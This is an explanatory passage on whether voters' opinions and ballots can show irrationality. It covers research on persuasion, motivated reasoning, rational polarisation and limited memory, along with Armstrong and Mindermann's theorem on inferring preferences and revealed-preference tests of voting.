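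*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) provides much more evidence that different groups' opinions move in the same direction. In one experiment, some people read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul proposing a flat tax, and a control group read nothing. The article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats on a seven-point scale. Among journalists, lawyers and others connected with policymaking, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Across many such experiments, an article or advertisement typically moves opinion about five percentage points towards its conclusion, and a third to a half of that change remains after ten days.

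Coppock found no case of *backlash*, in which information moves a group's views away from the conclusion the information supports. He also cites work by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found no backlash. Guess and Coppock looked for it in a nationally representative survey about gun control within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were strong, and did not find it either. They concede that averages can't rule out backlash in a few individuals, because other people moving in the expected direction might hide it.

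One would expect people with different priors to change their beliefs in parallel if they read the evidence similarly. If one voter gives a claim a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and both think a report is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, their probabilities rise by similar amounts, to 86% and 27%, and they still disagree.

Messages about who supports a policy work differently, according to Coppock. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. This response can also be sensible, since a voter may reasonably treat the other party's support as a warning, as California drivers did with insurers' support.

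### Telling a wish from a prior

So far the evidence of bias is mainly that people judge evidence more favorably when it supports their side. The political scientist Andrew Little has shown that this is hard to interpret, because if a person's wishes shift their conclusions by a fixed amount, their reasoning looks exactly like that of an unbiased person with a different prior.

Suppose Carl wants to believe that tariffs save jobs. On the evidence alone he would put the odds at 1 to 1, but his wish triples whatever odds the evidence supports, so he reports 3 to 1, or 75%. He then reads a study that is twice as likely to appear if tariffs don't save jobs as if they do. The evidence now supports odds of 1 to 2, and he reports 3 to 2, or 60%. Ines has no wishes about tariffs and has reached odds of 3 to 1 from the evidence she has seen. The same study moves her to 3 to 2 as well. She and Carl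 would also give identical answers after any other study a researcher could show them.

Asking people what they believed beforehand does not solve the problem, because what they want to be true has already shaped their answer. The same problem weakens the adjustment for earlier beliefs in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues. A researcher has to change what people want to be true while keeping the evidence the same, or find a question whose rational answer does not depend on earlier beliefs.

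The economist Michael Thaler did the latter. Participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects by giving a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants had to say how likely it was that their source was truthful.

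The midpoint makes the correct answer the same for everyone. If Ruth thinks "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the truthful source and the lying source each had an even chance of saying "higher". The message gives her no clue about which source sent it, so she should say 50%. Participants instead tended to put more trust in messages that favoured their own party. Differing priors can't explain this, because the correct answer doesn't depend on them.

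The design depends on people giving their real midpoint. Someone who privately expects a higher number but states a moderate one would be right to trust a message that the true number is higher. Even so, the design gives better evidence of motivated reasoning than the 1979 experiment, because it compares people with a standard that doesn't depend on what they already believed.

### Looking harder for flaws

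The philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that people can often predict which way their opinions will drift, but denies that this makes them irrational. His argument in *Rational Polarization* (2023) depends on people having evidence whose meaning is unclear to them. Danenberg lists the paper among the defences of polarisation that depart from the standard Bayesian account.

He illustrates it with word puzzles. Ruth sees "F?R?ST" and has to say how likely it is that some word fits. If she thinks of "forest", she is certain. If she thinks of nothing, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed it. Finding a word is clear evidence and failing to find one is not, so she tends to raise her estimate a lot in the first case and lower it only a little in the second.

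Suppose half the puzzles have a solution and Ruth finds 60% of those that exist. She is then certain 30% of the time. In the remaining cases, suppose she lowers her confidence only to 40%, because she suspects that she should have seen something. Her average confidence is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 40% = 58%

In Dorst's experiment, a coin toss determined whether a puzzle had a solution. One group got solvable puzzles when the coin landed heads, and the other group got them when it landed tails. Participants' confidence that a puzzle had a solution began at 50%, and searching for one raised it on average. The groups' opinions about how the coin had landed therefore tended to diverge, although the coin was fair and everyone knew the rules.

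Looking for a flaw in a study is a similar search. Finding one gives a clear reason to discount the study, but failing to find one proves little. Taber and Lodge found that their best-informed students searched mainly in the other side's studies. Someone who does this will collect reasons to discount those studies and few to discount her own side's. Dorst argues that each search can be worth making because she can expect it to make her beliefs more accurate, even though a long series of searches will predictably polarise her.

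An obvious objection is that Ruth should know how often she misses words. If she knows that she finds 60% of the words that exist, failing to find one should lower her confidence to 0.2/0.7, or 29%, not 40%. Her average confidence is then exactly 50%, and the drift disappears. Dorst replies that a rational person can be unsure what her own evidence supports. People don't usually keep a record of how many flaws they miss, for example. The economists' standard assumes that a rational person is never unsure what her evidence supports, whereas the cognitive scientists' definition seems closer to Dorst's view.

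The choice of where to search is harder to defend. A voter may have good reason to start with the studies that surprise her, but if she knows she rarely checks the others, she also has reason to be less sure of her conclusions. Dorst's mechanism could still explain a slow drift in opinion over years of reading that experiments with a single article would miss.

### Voters who can remember only a little

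Unlike Bayesian voters, real voters forget relevant information. Since Hellman and Cover (1970), engineers and economists have studied how someone with limited memory should learn. Andrea Wilson (2014) used such a model to explain apparent biases as the best use of that memory. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao 2025, revised October 2026) adds a well-informed source that wants to persuade the voter.

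In a simple version, suppose a policy works, so 70% of the reports about it are favourable. Ruth can't remember individual reports, only whether she is leaning for the policy, leaning against it, decided for it or decided against it. She starts with one of the two leanings, chosen by coin toss. A favourable report moves her from leaning against to leaning for, and if she already leans for the policy, it may make her decide for it. Unfavourable reports work the same way in the other direction, and she ignores all reports once she has decided.

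If she decides at the first report that agrees with her current leaning, she reaches the right decision about 75% of the time. If she decides on only one such occasion in a hundred, she is right about 84% of the time, because waiting makes her less likely to decide on a short run of misleading reports.

But it also makes her decision depend on chance. If Omar follows the same rule and reads the same reports, he may decide on a different day, when the latest reports point the other way. The two will reach opposite decisions about 26% of the time, even though they have the same goals, information and ability, and neither wants a particular answer. In Liu and Miao's full model, too, the chance of disagreement does not shrink to zero as the rule approaches the best possible one.

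Liu and Miao's voter stops listening to protect herself from manipulation. Suppose a campaign cannot invent reports but can choose when to stop publishing them. If Ruth could become permanently convinced to support the policy but never to oppose it, the campaign would only have to keep publishing until a lucky run of reports convinced her. She removes this advantage by being willing to settle permanently on either side, and by voting against the policy if the reports stop before she has decided. They find that defending herself this way is equivalent to losing only one memory state.

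On this account, voters who "made up their minds" long ago need not be lazy. But the model assumes that voters use the best rule available. Liu and Miao suggest that evolution or experience could have shaped this rule. A citizen whose vote almost never changes the result has had little chance to learn it from politics, though she might have learned it from dealing with salesmen. The model also predicts that someone who has decided will not respond to new information at all. Republican policy professionals had surely formed a view on taxes before they read Rand Paul's article, yet their views still moved by half a point. People may keep adjusting their opinions a little after they have settled how to vote, in which case the model describes their decisions better than their beliefs.

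## Whether a vote can prove that the voter is irrational

In a laboratory, researchers can control what people read and what they earn for a correct answer. After a real election, critics often have little more than the result, and some conclude from it that the other side's voters were irrational. When Donald Trump won the US presidency in 2016, many people said this about his supporters, and also said that the poorer ones had voted against their own economic interest.

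### Trump's voters and their goals

After the psychologist Keith Stanovich and two colleagues published a test of rational thinking, friends and conference organisers expected him to agree that Trump's voters were irrational. He responded in 2017 with the Quillette essay *Are Trump Voters Irrational?*, which examines voters' goals (instrumental rationality) and their beliefs (epistemic rationality). He concluded that Trump's voters were no less rational than Hillary Clinton's.

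The complaint that people vote against their economic interest is older than Trump's campaign. In *What's the Matter with Kansas?*, Thomas Frank asked why so many low-income Americans vote Republican when Democrats would give them more benefits. Stanovich replied that a utility function can include anything a person wants. Many of the professors and commentators who make the complaint say they vote against their own financial interest to help others, and they don't call themselves irrational. A poor voter who gives up benefits because they care more about abortion law or small government is making the same kind of choice.

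He made a similar argument about identity. Some people vote to express who they are, and the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that such symbolic acts can be rational even if they have no useful effect. The Loop's *The myth of the irrational populist* also defends populist voters, but it defines rationality as something like self-interest, a definition Stanovich rejects.

Other critics thought Trump's temperament should have ruled him out. Stanovich asked Democrats to imagine an election between the Republican senator Ted Cruz and Al Sharpton, a Democratic activist whose fitness for office they might doubt. Many admitted they would vote for Sharpton because of Supreme Court appointments, abortion and guns. Trump's voters had weighed temperament against policy in the same way, and decision theory does not determine how much weight each should get.

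Stanovich used what he called a *narrow* definition of rationality, which takes a person's goals as given. A *broad* definition also judges the goals. He preferred the narrow one because researchers can test whether people meet it, whereas no experiment could show that a worldview is irrational. But people hold some goals only because of a factual belief. If Carl wants a tariff only because he thinks it will save jobs, evidence about its effect on jobs bears on whether he should want it.

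Stanovich also claimed that it is irrational for people to think they can show that their own worldview is better than others within the Western political mainstream. That does not follow from the narrow definition. A critic can coherently make the moral judgement that Trump's programme is unjust.

### Trump's voters and their beliefs

Stanovich relied on comparisons between the parties to assess epistemic rationality. In a 2015 Pew Research Center quiz on current events, Republicans answered an average of 8.3 of 12 questions correctly and Democrats 7.9. Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 41 experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased towards evidence for their own side.

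These figures count against the claim that Trump's voters were *less* rational than Clinton's, although they describe Republicans and conservatives in general and the quiz took place before the election. The figures do not show that either group's beliefs fitted the evidence, since both could have been wrong. A voter might know the route of an oil pipeline, one of the Pew questions, and still be badly mistaken about who pays for a tariff.

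In *Do Voters Pursue Their Economic Self-Interest?*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2025) writes that economists usually explain a vote against economic interest in one of three ways: the politician misled voters, opponents blocked his promises, or voters misunderstood what his policies would do. Frankel thinks the first two fit Trump poorly, because Trump had by then done much of what he promised and his party controlled Congress. Frankel finds misunderstanding a better explanation of support for tariffs.

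Frankel adds a fourth possibility, that these voters were not trying to serve their economic interest at all. A voter may expect Trump to cut her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and accept this because she believes in self-reliance. She can use Medicaid until then without hypocrisy, because she wants everyone to give it up together. In a shorter version for IPS Journal, Frankel adds that people who go to the polls to support their team may also choose a candidate for that reason.

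He suspects that people express loyalty even when they describe the economy. In an October 2023 poll, 54% of US adults said their own finances were good and 73% said the national economy was poor, so at least 27% said both. Those answers are compatible, since someone who is doing well may know that others are struggling, but a partisan who disliked the president could also have given them.

Even so, many voters in 2024 cared about the economy. An opinion piece from Harvard Kennedy School (2025) reports exit polls in which 75% of voters called inflation a hardship. Gold (2025), in *It Should Be About the Economy*, argues that economic conditions still matter to American voters, though not always in the way conventional theory predicts. Frankel's fourth explanation therefore probably fits only some of Trump's voters, and their ballots do not show which ones.

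### Three voters, one ballot

Suppose Dana, Joan and Kim all voted for Trump, and all three depend on Medicaid. Losing it would cost each of them 10 units of utility. Each also likes his immigration policy, which is worth *b* to her. Let *p* be the amount by which she thinks his victory raises her chance of losing Medicaid. He is the better candidate for her if

b > 10p

| Voter | b | p | 10p | Better candidate, given her goals and beliefs |
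|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 | 0.7 | 7 | Trump |
| Joan | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | Trump |
| Kim | 2 | 0.7 | 7 | His opponent |

Suppose the evidence supports a *p* of 0.7. Dana's belief fits the evidence and her vote fits her goals. Joan's vote fits her goals, but her belief is wrong. If she saw the evidence and ignored it, she was epistemically irrational. If nobody told her about it, she was only misinformed. Kim voted against her own goals as she understood them.

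Even Kim may have voted rationally. Trump's victory leaves her 5 units worse off on balance, but if her chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, her vote lowers her expected utility by only 0.0000005 units. If she got even slightly more enjoyment than that from supporting Trump, she maximised expected utility. To show that she was irrational, an observer would have to know *b*, *p* and how much she enjoyed voting for him, none of which appears on her ballot.

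### Why more votes do not separate goals from errors

Watching a person for longer is not enough to solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a computer could learn what people want by observing what they do. In their model, a person has a goal and a *planner*, which includes all her biases and turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the actions.

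Suppose Dana always votes for the candidate who promises stricter border control. Each row of the table explains all her votes perfectly.

| What Dana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Stricter border control | She picks the candidate who offers most of what she wants |
| Looser border control | She picks the candidate who offers least of what she wants |
| Nothing at all | She votes for the stricter candidate regardless |
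| To cast exactly the votes she casts | She does what she wants most |
| To avoid casting those votes | She does what she wants least |

Any goal can be made to fit any behaviour in the same way, because one can always suppose a planner that turns that goal into that behaviour. Observing more elections would not rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and those explanations still fit.

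Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably select the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. A program containing the true explanation of Dana's behaviour can compute how she would vote in every case. With a few more lines, it can produce the explanation that she wants nothing and simply votes that way, so this absurd explanation is never much longer than the true one. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second row, also adds very little length.

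They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each human bias in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results on simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest.

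People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. One example is that a parent does not want her child to lose medical care. Learning what Dana wants by asking her also requires an assumption, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. Most people would accept that she usually tells the truth about her goals, and with that assumption her answers can rule out most of the table.

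The theorem does not show that Trump's voters were rational or that they were irrational, because their votes alone cannot establish either. Frank's complaint depends on assuming that poor voters mainly want money and services. Stanovich does not assume this, so he finds no error.

### What a voting record can refute

With suitable assumptions, a set of votes can contradict a theory. In *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, Degan and Merlo (2008) studied the theory that people always vote for the candidate whose political position is closest to their own. They assumed that researchers know the candidates' positions but not the voters'.

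A single election cannot refute this theory. Whomever Dana votes for, that candidate could be the one closest to her position. Two elections on the same day can refute it if politics has only one dimension, from left to right. Suppose the presidential candidates stand at −4 and 4, and the House candidates in Dana's district at 1 and 5. Anyone below 0 is closer to the left-wing presidential candidate, and anyone above 3 is closer to the right-wing House candidate. Voting for both of those candidates would contradict the theory, because Dana cannot be below 0 and above 3 at once.

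In general, the theory can be refuted when there are more elections than dimensions. With two candidates in each race and two dimensions, such as economics and immigration, three elections allow eight combinations of votes, of which at most seven fit the theory. With five elections, at most 16 of the 32 combinations fit.

Degan and Merlo applied the test to surveys from seven US presidential election years between 1972 and 2000. On a single left–right scale, only 3.3% of people's votes for president and the House contradicted the theory. With two dimensions, less than 1% of people who also voted for a senator contradicted the theory in any year.

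Some of this success is easy to achieve. When a researcher didn't know a candidate's position, the method chose the one that fitted the most votes, so these percentages are minimums. A person who tossed a coin in both races would pass the one-dimensional test about three quarters of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the candidates' positions but always voted for the same party would pass every time, provided that party's candidates were always on the same side of their opponents. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, which built on this work, ran a formal statistical test on three US national elections and strongly rejected the theory in all three.

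A voter can fail the test and still be rational. Dana may have voted for a House member she disagreed with because his office had sorted out her mother's pension. Her vote would then contradict the theory that only ideology matters to her, but it would be consistent with her maximising expected utility.

A voting record has to meet a much stricter condition to contradict utility maximisation itself. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences* and Degan and Merlo both assume a particular shape of preferences, but *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) starts without one. Without that assumption, any record of votes between two options fits some utility function, because a voter who is indifferent to everything could have cast any of those votes. If each vote shows a real preference, only a cycle contradicts the theory, such as Ruth voting for Hale over Moreno, Moreno over Park and Park over Hale.

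Elections rarely let voters reveal a cycle in their preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Americans who voted for a main candidate in 2016, 2020 and 2024 chose between Trump and, in turn, Clinton, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. They never chose between any two of Trump's opponents, so none of the eight possible voting records contains a cycle. Someone who voted for Trump, then Biden, then Trump again may have ranked Biden above Trump and Trump above the other two. Even a cycle would be weak evidence of irrationality, because a voter can change her mind between elections.

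Kalandrakis gets a stronger test by assuming that a voter likes options less the further they are from her ideal, in either direction. Suppose a voter prefers withdrawing all troops from a war to keeping 5,000 there, and also prefers sending 50,000 to keeping 5,000. No ideal point on a scale of troop numbers fits both votes. But she may think a country should either fight to win or leave, which is a coherent view. The test also requires the researcher to know where the options lie on the scale. Otherwise, any set of votes fits any ideal point.

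The experiments on rewording avoided these difficulties by offering the same two programmes under different descriptions. Elections almost never do this, and even when one does, the ballot is secret, so researchers usually cannot link the votes cast by the same person.

### Can a limit excuse every error?

Cognitive scientists face a similar charge. They can explain a voter's mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much time or memory, and they may always be able to find a limit that makes the mistake sensible.

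Critics have made this charge most forcefully against theories that treat the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argue that researchers can adjust the priors, the utilities and the assumed probability of the evidence until almost any behaviour looks nearly optimal. In one of their examples, football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. The researchers who studied this suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal if he stood still, so jumping maximises his utility. That is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, the same researchers could have explained it as maximising saves.

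In another example, moving objects seem slower in poor visibility. One group explained this by assuming people have a prior that things usually move slowly. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem to move faster when they are hard to see. Defenders of the theory answered that a different prior would also fit this result.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics had confused a framework with a model. They argued that one observation cannot refute a whole framework, such as the germ theory of disease. Scientists abandon a framework when it stops producing successful new predictions. A specific model can fail, provided researchers fix its assumptions in advance. For example, in the study of cake-baking times and similar predictions, researchers first gathered data on actual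 durations and then used those data as the prior.

Bowers and Davis answered that researchers still treat the success of such models as evidence that people are close to optimal. Their complaint is fair when researchers chose the assumptions to fit the result, but less fair when researchers measured them beforehand.

The same approach can test whether effort explains a voter's mistake. Suppose Joan values her time at $10 an hour, and a clear summary of Trump's plans for Medicaid takes six minutes to read, which costs her $1. A researcher offers her $5 for correctly answering a question about the plans. Reading the summary would raise her chance of being right from 50% to 90%, so it is worth $2. If she reads it and corrects her belief, effort may well explain why she was wrong before. If she refuses, the time it takes cannot be the reason she refused. Someone defending her rationality could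 add that she finds the summary unpleasant, but would then need to measure the unpleasantness separately too.

Researchers can sometimes infer a mental limit from behaviour. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated agents that had to remember an object while walking through a maze. Using fewer than 100 steps, they worked out how quickly an agent's memory faded. This does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Zhu and colleagues assumed that they knew the maze's layout and that the errors came from fading memory. They also built the agents to fit those assumptions. With a voter, researchers would first have to establish that memory was the problem.

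### Cohen's argument that experiments cannot show irrationality

In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a more general doubt in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a response to psychologists who had found widespread errors in logic and probability. He compared reasoning with grammar. People make slips when they speak, but linguists work out the rules of English from what native speakers, on reflection, accept as correct, so it would make no sense for a linguist to say that all native speakers have the wrong grammar.

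Cohen thought that philosophers justify a rule of reasoning by checking it against ordinary people's considered judgements about particular cases. Psychologists have to rely on the same judgements to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which he called *competence*. In his view, the rules therefore match the ability, and no experiment can show that the ability is faulty. When an experimenter marks an answer wrong, either the participant has slipped, lacks some piece of education or was misled by the question, or the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

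If Cohen is right, voters who change their answer when a pollster rewords a question have made a slip, like a speaker who loses track of a long sentence. His argument does not show that their votes are correct. It also concerns logic and probability, so it has little bearing on whether a voter's beliefs about Medicaid fit the evidence.

Stich, also a philosopher, thought such arguments were mistaken. He and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had pointed out that many people might, even on reflection, accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. On Cohen's account, the fallacy would then be a good rule for them, even though it would still lose them money.

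Edward Stein developed a related objection in *Without Good Reason* (1996), arguing that the rules of probability do not depend on how people reason in the way that the rules of English depend on how English speakers talk. When philosophers justify a rule, they can also consider mathematics, scientific evidence and the arguments of experts. The rules they justify may differ from those most people would accept, so whether people reason well remains a question for research.

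Stanovich answered Cohen with evidence about individual differences. If wrong answers were only random slips, people who got one problem wrong would be no more likely to get another wrong. He and Richard West found that people who reason well on one kind of problem tend to reason well on others, and that people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability give the standard answer more often on many problems. The second finding is also evidence against the idea that the experimenters had the wrong rule, though not conclusive evidence, since people with higher scores may just have had more schooling in the rule. On some problems, ability made little difference.

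People often recognise a good answer that they failed to find themselves. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, suggests that they often leave out part of the problem when they try to solve it. This fits Cohen's view that people have the necessary ability, but it also lets researchers show a person her mistake by her own standards, by setting out the full problem and asking whether she would still choose the same way.

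If Joan reads the summary and says she would now vote differently, she may only have learned something new, and her original vote may have been reasonable given what she knew. If Kim, who already expected to lose Medicaid, changes her mind after someone lays out her own goals and beliefs side by side, she more likely made a mistake. But she may also have been talked out of a good answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.
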